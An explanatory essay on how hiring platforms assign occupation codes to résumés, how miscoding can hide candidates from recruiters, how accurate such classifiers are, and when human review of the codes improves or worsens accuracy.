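# Wrong occupation codes in hiring platforms: harm to candidates and the case for human review

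## How a résumé gets an occupation code and what platforms do with it

Occupation classification means matching a job, described in someone's own words, to an entry in a standard list of occupations. Government statisticians do it to count workers. Hiring platforms do it to résumés and job postings, mostly with software, because one person writes "SEO consultant" where another writes "search engine optimization consultant", and a recruiter who searches for one usually wants both. The entry the software picks is the occupation code. A code that doesn't fit the person's work is a misclassification, and it may affect which searches the candidate appears in and which jobs they see.

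In *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification*, Achananuparp and Lim (2025) warned that a hiring platform might overestimate its classifier's accuracy and put a résumé under the wrong occupation, which could hurt the candidate's job prospects. They advised that such systems should "complement rather than fully replace human judgment".

This caution comes from the paper's ethics section, not from its experiments, which measure how often software assigns the right code to a job record. No recruiters or applicants took part, and the warning cites no case of a person harmed. It could still be right, but that depends a good deal on how a résumé gets its code and what a platform uses the code for.

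### Occupation lists and their levels

The US list is the Standard Occupational Classification, or SOC, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. O*NET-SOC extends it with finer entries. The codes work a little like postal codes, in that each further digit narrows the area. The route from the widest group down to Data Scientists looks like this:

| Level | Entries at this level | Code for Data Scientists |
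|---|---|---|
| Major group (2 digits) | 23 | 15 |
| Minor group (3 digits) | 98 | 15-2 |
| Broad occupation (5 digits) | 459 | 15-205 |
| Detailed occupation (6 digits) | 867 | 15-2051 |
| Specific occupation (8 digits) | 1,016 | 15-2051.00 |

(The first four counts are for the 2018 SOC, as *Towards Job-Transition-Tag Graph for a Better Job Title Representation Learning* (2022) gives them; the last is for O*NET-SOC 2019.)

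An accuracy figure depends on how many digits of the code are compared. If the software gives a data scientist the code of another occupation in group 15, which covers all computer and mathematical work, the result is wrong at eight digits but correct at two.

ISCO is the international standard list of occupations, and ESCO is a European list of occupations and skills linked to it. In *Natural Language Processing for Human Resources*, Otani, Bhutani and Hruschka (2024) count ESCO among the large lists that experts have built, and note that such lists are hard to maintain.

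Some platforms have found the public lists too coarse. *Towards a Job Title Classification System* (Javed, McNair and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem at CareerBuilder, a US job board. The 2010 version of O*NET it used had two codes for all of software development, so Java developers and machine learning engineers were grouped together and CareerBuilder couldn't narrow its search results any further. CareerBuilder built its own finer categories, called Carotene, and *Hierarchical Job Classification with Similarity Graph Integration* (Kabir, Abdelfatah and colleagues, 2025) shows them still in use, each under a SOC group. LinkedIn moved further from the public lists. By 2020 its in-house list had 30,000 job titles, about thirty times the number of specific occupations in O*NET-SOC (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Job Understanding at LinkedIn*). The "occupation" on a commercial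 platform is therefore often an entry in a private list, and test results on SOC codes apply to it only roughly.

### From résumé to code

The software first has to extract text from the résumé, which arrives as a PDF with columns and bullet points. The layout matters because a company name next to a range of dates, for example, is probably an employer. Otani and colleagues describe a design from 2005 that first divides the résumé into sections, then labels the details in each one.

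Next, the software isolates job titles and employers. A résumé usually lists several jobs, so strictly speaking a code belongs to a job rather than to a person. LinkedIn's developer documentation page *Titles* describes mapping each position to a list of standardized titles and to broader groupings of those titles.

After this, the classifier may receive very little information. The records that Achananuparp and Lim used contain only a job title and a company name, about six words in all, and leave out the duties, the skills and the rest of the career. This makes classification harder because titles are ambiguous. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) points out that people with similar jobs use different titles, and that the same title can mean different occupations in different firms. Revelio Labs, which supplied the data for that labour-market study, uses job descriptions,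 skills, coworkers and earlier jobs as well as the title.

For a long time, the standard way to assign an occupation code was to use a supervised classifier, a program that learns from examples that already have the right label. CareerBuilder's classifier is well documented. It was tested on job postings, though the company also classified résumés. Javed and colleagues started with 3.6 million postings from late 2012, each of which needed a SOC label. Paying people to label them would have cost too much, so they ran the postings through another company's classifier and trained on its output. A classifier trained this way can learn the other one's mistakes along with its correct answers. They also had far more engineering postings than military ones, so they capped each major group at 150,000, which left 1.8 million postings.

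Their design had two stages. A support vector machine, which learns boundaries between categories from word patterns, chose one of the 23 major groups. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks for the most similar stored examples, then chose a finer title. *Semantic Similarity Strategies for Job Title Classification* (2016) describes an early Carotene with the same layout and explains that the second stage considers only titles from the group the first stage picked. If the first stage puts a nurse's job in the wrong major group, the second stage cannot correct the error. Javed and colleagues gave this as their reason for using the stronger method first. The newer model from Kabir and colleagues assigns both levels at once.

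Language models allow a different approach, which needs no training on labelled résumés. Achananuparp and Lim split it into three stages:

1. Inference. The model receives the job title and employer, along with one worked example that contains the official O*NET-SOC description of the correct occupation. It writes out what the person probably does and proposes a SOC title and code.
2. Retrieval. A second program converts that output into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a text, and does the same for every entry in O*NET-SOC. It ranks the entries by cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u||v|}$, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction, and keeps the top ten.
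3. Reranking. The model gets the original title and employer again, now with the ten candidates, and puts them in order of fit. The first becomes the code. The model can also answer that none of them applies.

The system uses retrieval because most of the language models tested could not reliably recall codes from memory, and they did worse with eight-digit codes than with two-digit ones. The tests date from 2024, and those models are now well out of date. The search uses the model's guess about the job, not the job title itself. If the guess is wrong about the work, the right entry may not make the top ten, and the reranking stage can only choose from the entries it receives.

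Achananuparp and Lim show that their pipeline beats simpler ways of using language models. They couldn't compare it with the older approach, a conventional supervised classifier, because they had no labelled data to train one. A pipeline like theirs is easier to extend, since it needs only a new entry with a decent description for each new occupation, whereas a supervised classifier needs new examples.

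LinkedIn now uses an approach in between for job postings. *Unified Semantic Modeling Framework for Large-Scale Job Understanding at LinkedIn* (Xu, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced its separate models for each attribute of a job, such as title or seniority, with one small language model that has light add-ons for particular attributes. Large commercial models were too slow and expensive. Occupation is the only attribute with so many possible values that the system has to retrieve a shortlist before the model can choose. Adding descriptions to the occupation entries made the right one 4.7% more likely to appear in the top 20, consistent with the Singapore result that retrieval works better on descriptions than on titles alone.

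### What platforms do with the code

Javed and colleagues report that CareerBuilder uses occupation classification in search and recommendation, and in labour-market analysis for employers. They also give limited evidence that classification affects behaviour. For three weeks, CareerBuilder ran a finer classifier for healthcare jobs alongside the existing one, and the share of visitors who clicked "Apply Now" was 1.7% higher with the finer version. The effect is modest and concerns postings, but it came from a better classifier while the jobs stayed the same.

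Microsoft's *Consumer Profiling Report*, a filing required by the EU's Digital Markets Act, gives the clearest account of the candidate's side. It describes how LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, profiled its users as of 6 January 2024. LinkedIn converts members' typed job titles to standardized ones "on the backend". In the report's example, an SEO consultant's title becomes "Search Engine Optimization consultant" so that a search for the full phrase will find that person. Titles are also used by the tool that recruiters use to search for candidates and by the model that recommends jobs to members. A wrong standardized title could therefore hide a member from recruiters and fill the member's job feed with the wrong work.

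The job posting also has an occupation code, which has to match the candidate's. Li and colleagues describe standardized postings reaching LinkedIn's job search, job alerts and recommendations within minutes. A candidate with a correct code can still miss a job if the posting's code is wrong. If a platform ranks jobs by occupation, a mismatch moves the job down the page, though other signals may move it back up. If the platform filters by occupation, the job doesn't appear at all. LinkedIn uses occupation as a filter. Xu and colleagues list it among the company's "essential job filters" and describe these attributes as "treated as facts or important requirements", even though a model has predicted the occupation from noisy text.

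*From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example* (2017), a LinkedIn study, shows what can happen when a job title has no standard counterpart. Recruiters named an ideal candidate, and the system built a search from that person's profile. In about two thirds of the 100 abandoned searches examined, the generated query was at fault, most often because the ideal candidate had a title like "lead data werewolf" or "ethical iOS hacker". The system couldn't map the title to its list, so it couldn't widen the search to similar titles, and the recruiter got few results or none. In these cases the code was missing rather than wrong, and the recruiter was the one who lost out. The same gap would presumably also make candidates with such titles harder to find.

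People tend to fear screening most, but the evidence that platforms use occupation codes for it is weaker. A screening rule filters out applicants who don't meet a condition, such as five years in an occupation, and an occupation code could easily be used to check that condition. Li and colleagues say LinkedIn can automatically evaluate an applicant's fit by comparing a posting's requirements with the standardized data on the applicant's profile, but they are talking about skills and screening questions. Neither LinkedIn nor CareerBuilder describes rejecting anyone on an occupation code alone.

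Occupation codes do individuals the least harm when they are used for labour-market data. The analytics company Lightcast has assigned SOC codes to roughly 141.6 million US profiles, and Achananuparp and Lim drew their test records from that collection. A wrong code there makes a count slightly inaccurate, but the person doesn't lose an interview unless someone reuses the code to decide whom to invite.

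### Matching without a single code

Some systems match candidates to jobs without using an occupation code. Otani and colleagues note that researchers typically treat job recommendation as a problem of matching the text of a résumé to the text of a job description. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, works this way. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, describes Jobindex's recommender as a cross-encoder, a model that takes the text of a posting and a CV together and produces one matching score. The portal shows recruiters the highest-scoring CVs. An odd job title does less damage in this kind of system because the model also uses the rest of the CV.

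A wrong category may still harm Jobindex candidates, because the same recruiters also search a database of over 180,000 CVs by hand, using a tool that includes job titles and job categories among its options. A candidate can therefore do well in one kind of matching and badly in another on the same platform. LinkedIn is similar. *MixLM* (2025) describes a job search there that uses the meaning of a query and depends less on exact words, but the occupation filters that Xu and colleagues describe were still in place the following year.

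LinkedIn has a third design, which uses many labels instead of one. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a system that checks each member's profile against a catalogue of qualifications and stores the ones that the profile seems to support. A registered nurse with five years in intensive care would get one label for the licence and another for the intensive-care experience. A mistake in one label doesn't affect the others, so each label matters less. But the labels persist, and other LinkedIn systems reuse them without checking the profile again. The paper acknowledges that the labels are model predictions that nobody has independently verified, and it does not evaluate their later effects on members.

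So the warning from Singapore applies with different force to different platforms. It bites hardest where one code per job works as a filter.

### Measures of accuracy

Top-1 precision is the share of records whose first-ranked code is judged correct. It is usually the main figure reported, which is sensible because a platform typically acts on the first code and ignores the rest. The true positive rate is calculated separately for each occupation. It is the share of people belonging to that occupation whom the classifier (or a human reviewer) places in it.

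A classifier can have high top-1 precision overall and still have a low true positive rate for one occupation. In an invented batch of 1,000 résumés, 20 are from paralegals. The classifier codes 950 résumés correctly, for a top-1 precision of 95%. But 12 of its 50 mistakes are paralegals coded as legal secretaries, so the true positive rate for paralegals is 8 out of 20, or 40%. A platform that tracks only top-1 precision would miss this problem.

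Both measures need a correct answer to compare with, and people don't always agree on one. Inter-coder agreement is how often two trained people give the same record the same code. Where it is low, a classifier's "error" may be a judgment call. Results also depend on where the test records come from. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source than the training data, such as résumés from one site for a classifier trained on résumés from another. This test is usually harder, and it is closer to what a platform faces when it buys a classifier from someone else.

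Many classifiers also put out a score for how certain they are. In LinkedIn's qualification system, the model produces a raw value $z$ for each of the answers YES and NO, and the score is

$$s = \frac{e^{z(\text{YES})}}{e^{z(\text{YES})} + e^{z(\text{NO})}}.$$

The system accepts the label when $s$ reaches a threshold, by default 0.5. Raising the threshold gives fewer wrong labels but more missing ones. A confidence threshold for occupation codes works the same way. The platform accepts codes above it without review, and a person can review those below it. However, a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being right, as *From Generation to Scoring* notes about its own scores. Strict thresholds can also exclude many titles. In the 2022 job-title study in the table above, researchers ran 30,000 titles through an automatic SOC coder and dropped those with a match score below 70 out of 100,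 which left 12,908 unique titles.

### What counts as human review

Human review means that a person checks a code or a recommendation and can change it before it affects the candidate. It doesn't count as review if the person can see the code but not change it, or finds the error only after the job is no longer open.

Kaya and Bogers use a distinction from earlier work on human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in every decision. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the system and steps in when something looks wrong. With a human out of the loop, the system runs by itself. A platform could truthfully claim "human oversight" under either of the first two, but a misclassified candidate's odds of having the error caught are very different. A supervisor who watches overall figures will probably notice if the classifier breaks down, but has little chance of noticing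 one paralegal miscoded as a legal secretary.

Human review doesn't guarantee that errors are corrected, because a reviewer may accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Researchers call this over-reliance.

LinkedIn's job-posting process, as Li and colleagues described it in 2020, is a good example of review by someone who knows the job. The software suggested standardized titles, and the person posting the job picked one or typed another. LinkedIn then used those choices as training data. Microsoft's report describes no such step for members, whose titles LinkedIn converts in the background. The report also states that LinkedIn makes no decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Recruiters do choose whom to contact, but they choose from search results that the software has already compiled, partly using those titles.

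## How a wrong code costs a candidate work, and when review would help

There is little direct evidence that people lose work because of a wrong occupation code, so the case for harm is mostly theoretical. It rests on how platforms use the codes, some arithmetic, and research on hiring software in general.

### One data scientist, two wrong codes

Suppose a candidate, Hanna, has six years' experience as a data scientist and her current job title is "data specialist". The correct code for her job is 15-2051, data scientist, but the classifier assigns 15-2041, statistician. This is a near miss, because both occupations belong to minor group 15-2 and share much of their work. Some months later, the platform updates its classifier, and the new version assigns 43-9021, data entry keyer. This is a far miss, because that occupation belongs to a different major group, office and administrative support.

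A recruiter who filters a search by "Data Scientists" won't see Hanna under either wrong code, because an exact filter excludes close codes as well as distant ones. Achananuparp and Lim warn that "even minor errors" can have significant effects downstream, and this is one way that could happen. If the filter covers the whole of group 15-2, the recruiter will see Hanna if she is coded as a statistician, but not if she is coded as a data entry keyer.

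A near miss does less harm in job alerts. If Hanna is coded as a statistician, she gets alerts for statistician jobs, some of which she could do. If she is coded as a data entry keyer, a far miss, she gets alerts for clerical jobs, which are nearly useless to her. But she would probably notice that something was wrong and might change her job title. The near miss could last for years, because alerts for statistician jobs look plausible.

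A screening rule is the most hypothetical of these routes. Suppose an employer requires five years as a data scientist, and the software adds up the years in jobs with that code. Hanna has worked as a data scientist for six years, in two jobs of two years each and two of one year each. If the classifier miscodes one of the two-year jobs, the software counts four years and rejects her, but if it miscodes a one-year job, she still passes with five.

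The simulation in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses career data with nearly 100 million profiles and over 460 million jobs, each with a SOC code. That is more than four jobs per profile on average. If a classifier is right 80% of the time on each job, and its errors are independent, it gets all four codes right for a candidate with four jobs only $0.8^4 = 41\%$ of the time. (The 80% is a round number close to 0.81, the best top-1 precision that Achananuparp and Lim measured.) The 41% is probably too low, because people often hold several jobs with similar titles, and a classifier that codes "data specialist" correctly once will probably do so again. If the four codes were always right or wrong together, the figure would be 80%, and the true figure is presumably somewhere in between. A wrong code on an old job does no harm if nobody searches or screens on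 it.

### Why nobody notices the missing candidate

Suppose 500 qualified data scientists are on a platform and the classifier's true positive rate for the occupation is 0.8. A search filtered by occupation can find 400 of them but will miss the other 100.

The recruiter has 400 good candidates for one job and no reason to suspect a problem. Each hidden candidate also loses little in a single search, since if all 500 had an equal chance, each would have a 1 in 500 chance of getting the job. But the platform keeps the wrong code and uses it again in later searches. Over 200 searches like this one, a candidate with a 1 in 500 chance each time would have about a 33% chance of getting at least one job, while a hidden candidate has no chance through these searches.

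A recruiter who never found Hanna doesn't send her a rejection. She hears nothing and can't tell whether the reason is a wrong code, a weak job market or strong competition, so she doesn't complain.

The platform's usual data doesn't reveal the error either. Search and recommendation systems commonly learn from what users do, such as which profiles recruiters open. If the classifier codes a data entry keyer as a data scientist, recruiters see the profile in their results and skip it, which signals a possible error. But recruiters looking for data scientists never see a data scientist who was coded as a data entry keyer, so their behavior gives no sign of the mistake. This feedback can therefore improve the results recruiters see without restoring the candidates missing from them. To find those candidates, someone has to check profiles that the search did not return.

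Candidates sometimes find out why they were rejected. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. Behm was rejected repeatedly before he learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly marked him down for a mental health condition. His case did not involve occupation codes, but it shows how much information a candidate may need to find the cause, even with several rejections to compare.

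### When several platforms share a classifier

Hanna can put her profile on more than one platform, which ought to protect her. How much it does depends on whether the platforms make the same mistakes. Suppose there are five, and each misses 20% of data scientists:

| Platforms that miss the candidate | Independent errors | One shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% of candidates | 80% |
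| One to four | 67.2% | 0% |
| All five | 0.03% | 20% |

The average candidate is missing from one platform in both columns. Sharing a classifier is better for the 80% of candidates who then appear on every platform, but far worse for the 20% who appear on none.

Real platforms probably fall between the two columns. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that most decision-makers lack the resources to build their own automated systems, which pushes them towards the same suppliers. Even platforms with their own software may share errors. CareerBuilder trained its classifier on the output of another company's classifier, and an ambiguous title like "data specialist" is likely to confuse any system that sees only the title.

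The research on shared algorithms covers hiring software in general, not occupation codes specifically. Much of it builds on *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own evaluators.

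When both firms use the same algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the runner-up from a ranking that already contains mistakes. If it uses its own evaluator instead, it gets a new ranking of the remaining candidates. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better, on average, than the second choice in that same ranking. The algorithm therefore has to be more accurate than the firm's own evaluator by some margin to make up for losing the new ranking.

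Kleinberg and Raghavan focus mainly on the quality of the people hired, though they also mention that some applicants might be "locked out of the market". Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made this exclusion their central concern in 2022. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism*, they argue that systemic exclusion, where the same people lose out everywhere, is unfair to those people even when overall accuracy is high.

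To measure it, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divide the rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate that chance alone would produce:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

An $H$ of 1 means that people fail everywhere no more often than independent errors would predict. For the five platforms with a shared classifier, $H = 0.2/0.2^5 = 625$. In experiments on three standard fairness datasets, systems that shared training data reliably had a higher $H$. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model to each task.

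*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test in hiring so far of whether applicants are rejected everywhere more often than chance predicts. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently turned down the average share of applicants, 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, again more than chance predicts. The paper also examines an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and finds that the rate of rejection everywhere was close to what chance would produce.

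They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied to. Every applicant passed at least 52 models. But an applicant would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

This study is relevant to occupation codes because Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, much as a platform stores and reuses a code. Otherwise the comparison is loose. Playing a game differs from having a résumé classified. The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the people with no recommendations may have been poor candidates for the positions they chose.

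Two simulations with language models come closer to résumé screening. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each pick a model at random and interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants still got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices were independent, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, would get none, so using different models protects applicants much less than one might hope.

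Bone and colleagues compared ten language models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two candidates for the same vacancy. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models passed over more often than not rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of this increase occurred because the models had become better at judging qualifications. This is a problem for calculations of shared errors, because systems can agree because they are right. The study also included no misclassified candidates, since the researchers drew each vacancy and both of its candidates from the same SOC occupation.

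Hedden and Raghavan offer the most serious counterargument. (Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model.) They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who ends up without one, but not how many people do. Independent algorithms do lead to more hires when firms hire everyone above a fixed score, but only, they say, because that example adds jobs. Kim and colleagues' simulation is consistent with this argument. When each firm had exactly one job to fill, the applicants who found work under a single shared model got jobs they liked better, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when there is only one algorithm to check.

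They are right that these errors don't change total unemployment, since another data scientist gets the job when a search misses Hanna. Their answer on fairness is less convincing for occupation codes. They consider the view that people with equal claims to a good should have equal chances of getting it, and reply that job candidates differ in merit, so their claims are not equal. But we assumed that the 100 hidden data scientists are as qualified as the 400 visible ones, so their claims are equal. The wrong code still gives them a lower chance of getting the job, for a reason unrelated to merit.

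### The arguments for and against human review

Human reviewers still have an advantage over a language model when the résumé doesn't contain the information needed to choose the right code. They may know what "data specialist" means at a particular insurer, or they can ask Hanna. The usual argument for review is that a person can use context the classifier lacked. In the Singapore study, the software had only a job title and an employer. A reviewer could read the rest of the résumé and see that Hanna builds models all day. That argument is weaker now that a language model can read the whole résumé too.

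Review can also give candidates a way to correct a wrong code, but only if they can see it. A reviewer who waits for complaints will never hear from the 100 people missing from the search, so the check has to happen before the code is used, or at least not depend on a complaint. Review also makes someone responsible for the code if a named person has to approve it. Otherwise, the platform and its software supplier can blame each other.

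Kleinberg and Raghavan's model suggests that review also helps because reviewers make different mistakes from the software and from each other. If each of the five platforms sharing one classifier has a reviewer who catches half of its errors, independently of the other reviewers, the share of candidates missing from all five falls from 20% to $0.2 \times 0.5^5$, or about 0.6%. If all five reviewers catch the same easy half, it falls only to 10%. (Both figures ignore any correct codes that reviewers change to wrong ones.) The benefit therefore depends on reviewers making their own judgments, which is harder when they can already see the software's answer.

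Human reviewers also make mistakes. Occupation coding is a skilled job, and Achananuparp and Lim say that non-experts would need rigorous training to do it well. Reviewers can also be biased. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) note that bias in human résumé screening is well documented, although it varies a lot between employers. According to the pymetrics study, some research on people working with hiring algorithms finds that following the recommendations leads to better or less conventional hires, while other research finds that people who see recommendations discriminate more than people working alone.

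The biggest obstacle to human review may be the time it takes. The positions in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications on average, which the researchers judged too many to review by hand. A platform would only need to check each job on a profile once, but at one minute each, checking the 460 million jobs in Bone and colleagues' source data would still take about 3,800 person-years.

If a platform hurries its reviewers to save money, they may accept nearly every code without scrutiny. This could be worse than having no review, because the errors would remain while the platform would be paying for the reviews and could claim that a human had checked every code.

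### The break-even condition

Whether review improves the codes overall comes down to three numbers. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that reviewers fix, and $d$ the share of its correct codes that reviewers change to wrong ones. After review, the accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)c.$$

The change is $a' - a = (1-a)c - ad$, so review helps only if

$$(1-a)c > ad.$$

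When 80% of codes are correct ($a = 0.8$), a reviewer who fixes half the errors but spoils 5% of the correct codes raises accuracy by 6 percentage points. If the reviewer spoils 15% instead, accuracy falls by 2 points. There are four correct codes for every wrong one, so spoiling 1% of the correct codes cancels the gain from fixing 4% of the wrong ones.

This gets harder as classifiers improve. The table keeps the same reviewer, with $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0.05$, and changes only the classifier:

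| Classifier accuracy | Change from review | Highest $d$ at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +17 points | 33% |
| 80% | +6 points | 12.5% |
| 90% | +0.5 points | 5.6% |
| 95% | −2.3 points | 2.6% |

A reviewer who clearly helps when the classifier is 80% accurate does harm when it is 95% accurate. An obvious response is to send reviewers only the records below a confidence threshold, so that the classifier's accuracy $a$ is low among the records they see. This works only if the classifier's errors tend to have low confidence scores.

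The table treats $c$ and $d$ as fixed, but they almost certainly vary. The errors that remain after a classifier improves may be harder to catch, which would lower $c$. Reviewers who rarely see an error may also stop looking for one, which would lower $c$ further and might lower $d$ too. Both values have to be measured in experiments on real reviewers.

The condition also counts every error equally, but a reviewer might mostly correct codes that are far from the right occupation and, when wrong, mostly introduce codes that are close to it. In the example above where review lowers accuracy, the reviewer fixes 10 codes in every 100 and spoils 12. If each fix does twice as much good as each spoiled code does harm, the review is still worth doing. The fixes lose this extra value if recruiters filter by exact code, because a close code then hides a candidate just as completely as a distant one.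 Reviewers may also help in one occupation and do harm in another, or errors may fall more heavily on one gender, and an overall average would not show either.

Even a correct code gives a candidate only a chance at work. If the 6-point gain carried over to the true positive rate for data scientists, 30 of the 100 missing people would appear in the search. The recruiter would still hire one person, and the 400 who were already visible would each have slightly worse odds of being hired.

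## How accurate the classifiers are, and why tests overstate it

The break-even condition depends on the classifier's accuracy, so a platform that overestimates that accuracy will review too little. Researchers have measured the accuracy of occupation classifiers on résumé records and on job histories from surveys and health studies, but mostly not on live hiring platforms.

### The Jobs12K test

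Achananuparp and Lim, who gave the warning from Singapore, also built a test set called Jobs12K. They drew its 11,920 job records, each just a job title and an employer, from Lightcast's collection of US profiles. To cover many kinds of work, they took the 596 six-digit codes that Lightcast's own software had assigned to at least 20 records and picked 20 records at random for each. The systems being tested had to produce the full eight-digit code.

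The full pipeline running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model, had the best top-1 precision, at 81.1%. It scored between 76% and 79% on four other small models. Lightcast's codes scored 63.4%. When the researchers switched off retrieval and reranking, so that the models had to name the code from memory, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to about 50% and three of the other models fell below 10%.

These figures depend on how the researchers decided which codes were right, because nobody had labelled the 11,920 records beforehand. Taken at face value, the figures mean that more than a third of the vendor's codes were wrong and that a better system would remove about half of those errors.

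### A language model as the judge

For each record, GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, received the codes that the tested systems had proposed, in shuffled order, and either picked the most suitable one or rejected them all. It did this three times per record, and the majority answer became the "correct" code.

Given an occupation's official title, GPT-4o produced the right eight-digit code 91% of the time. Working out what "data specialist" means at a particular insurer is harder, and for that GPT-4o had the same half-dozen words to go on as the systems it was judging. The test therefore can't detect a misreading that the classifier and GPT-4o share. If the pipeline codes Hanna as a data entry keyer because her title suggests it, GPT-4o may well accept that code for the same reason, and the test would count it as correct.

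The scores may also be too high because GPT-4o chose from the systems' own answers. If no system had proposed the right code, GPT-4o should have answered "none", but if it chose the least bad option instead, at least one system got a point for a wrong code. GPT-4o and the model behind the top score also come from the same company and may have similar biases, but this probably had little effect because the five models' scores didn't differ significantly.

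To check GPT-4o's work as the judge, one person who knew O*NET-SOC fairly well independently coded 100 of the records. Achananuparp and Lim report an "82% correlation", which presumably means that the person and GPT-4o chose the same code for 82 records. They call this preliminary evidence that GPT-4o can stand in for a human, and list the small sample as a limitation.

The other 18% leaves a lot of room. Let $m$ be the share of records on which the classifier matches the judge, $j$ the share on which the judge matches the person, and $p$ the share on which the classifier matches the person, which is what we want to know. Then

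$$m - (1-j) \;\le\; p \;\le\; m + (1-j).$$

With $m = 0.81$ and $j = 0.82$, $p$ could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.99. It is 0.63 if all the judge's disagreements with the person are on records where the classifier was counted as right. It is 0.99 if they are all on records where the classifier was counted as wrong, and the classifier had chosen the person's code each time.

Neither extreme is likely. If the judge disagrees with the person equally often whether or not the classifier matches the judge, $p$ lies between 66% and 70%. But the judge and the person probably disagree more often on ambiguous titles, where the classifier also disagrees with the judge more often. If the classifier matches the judge on only half of the records where the judge and the person disagree, $p$ lies between 72% and 81%. So a figure in the 70s seems a fair guess for the classifier's agreement with this particular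 person. The check was also small, and 82 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 88%.

This uncertainty is large enough to change whether a platform should pay for review. The reviewer described earlier, who fixes half the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct codes, would raise accuracy by about 15 percentage points if the classifier were right 63% of the time, but would lower it by more than 4 points if it were right 99% of the time.

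### Easier records than a platform gets

Before sampling the data, the researchers removed titles longer than seven words and titles with non-alphanumeric characters. Taken literally, the second rule drops "C++ Developer" and "Vice President, Sales". They also removed titles that combined several roles, titles containing "student", "intern" or "owner", and records with missing locations or dates. These steps are sensible for a study of methods, but a hiring platform still has to handle titles like "Office Manager / Bookkeeper". Removing these records very likely raised the scores, though the study gives no figure for the records it left out.

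The effect of sampling 20 records per code is harder to predict. Common occupations make up most of the profiles on a real platform, but Jobs12K gives rare occupations equal weight. If the classifier does better on common occupations, its accuracy across all profiles would be higher than the test suggests. On the other hand, the sample leaves out roughly 270 of the 867 detailed occupations because Lightcast's codes for them appeared on too few records. The sample also wasn't truly even across occupations, because the researchers sorted the records by Lightcast's codes, many of which were wrong.

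With only twenty records, a platform also can't tell much about how accurately the classifier codes any one occupation, such as paralegals. If the classifier gets 16 of 20 right, its true accuracy for that occupation could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

Jobs12K was harder than a platform's own task in one respect, because it gave classifiers only a job title and an employer, and a platform can give its classifier more. But more text doesn't always help. *How Standardized is Occupational Coding?* (Massing, Wasmer and colleagues, 2019) compared how German agencies coded the same survey answers and found, as earlier work had, that human coders agree less on longer answers. A long description can mention work that belongs to several occupations.

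### The same records, rated by people

The Singapore group also had people rate codes for the Jobs12K records. Achananuparp, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis*, needed occupation codes for a study of careers and didn't trust the ones that came with Lightcast's data. The first author had checked 1,240 records from the 124 most popular codes and found only about 63% of Lightcast's codes correct. The team therefore built a cheaper method, FewSOC, which gives GPT-3.5 Turbo 17 worked examples and asks it to code five records at a time. (The paper appeared in November 2025, but the ratings date from October 2023.)

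Twenty-seven experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated the proposed codes. For each item, they saw a job title, an employer, a proposed code and the official description of that occupation, then rated the fit from 1 (totally inaccurate) to 4 (totally accurate). Three workers rated each item, spending about 10 seconds on it for three cents. FewSOC scored 72% and Lightcast 65%.

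This test used a looser definition of "correct" than the GPT-4o test. A code passed if its average rating, weighted by how reliable each worker had been, was at least 3. Workers were told to give a 3 to a related role that used similar skills at the same level of seniority. The code for statistician would therefore probably pass for Hanna, the data scientist, even though a recruiter filtering by exact code would not see her.

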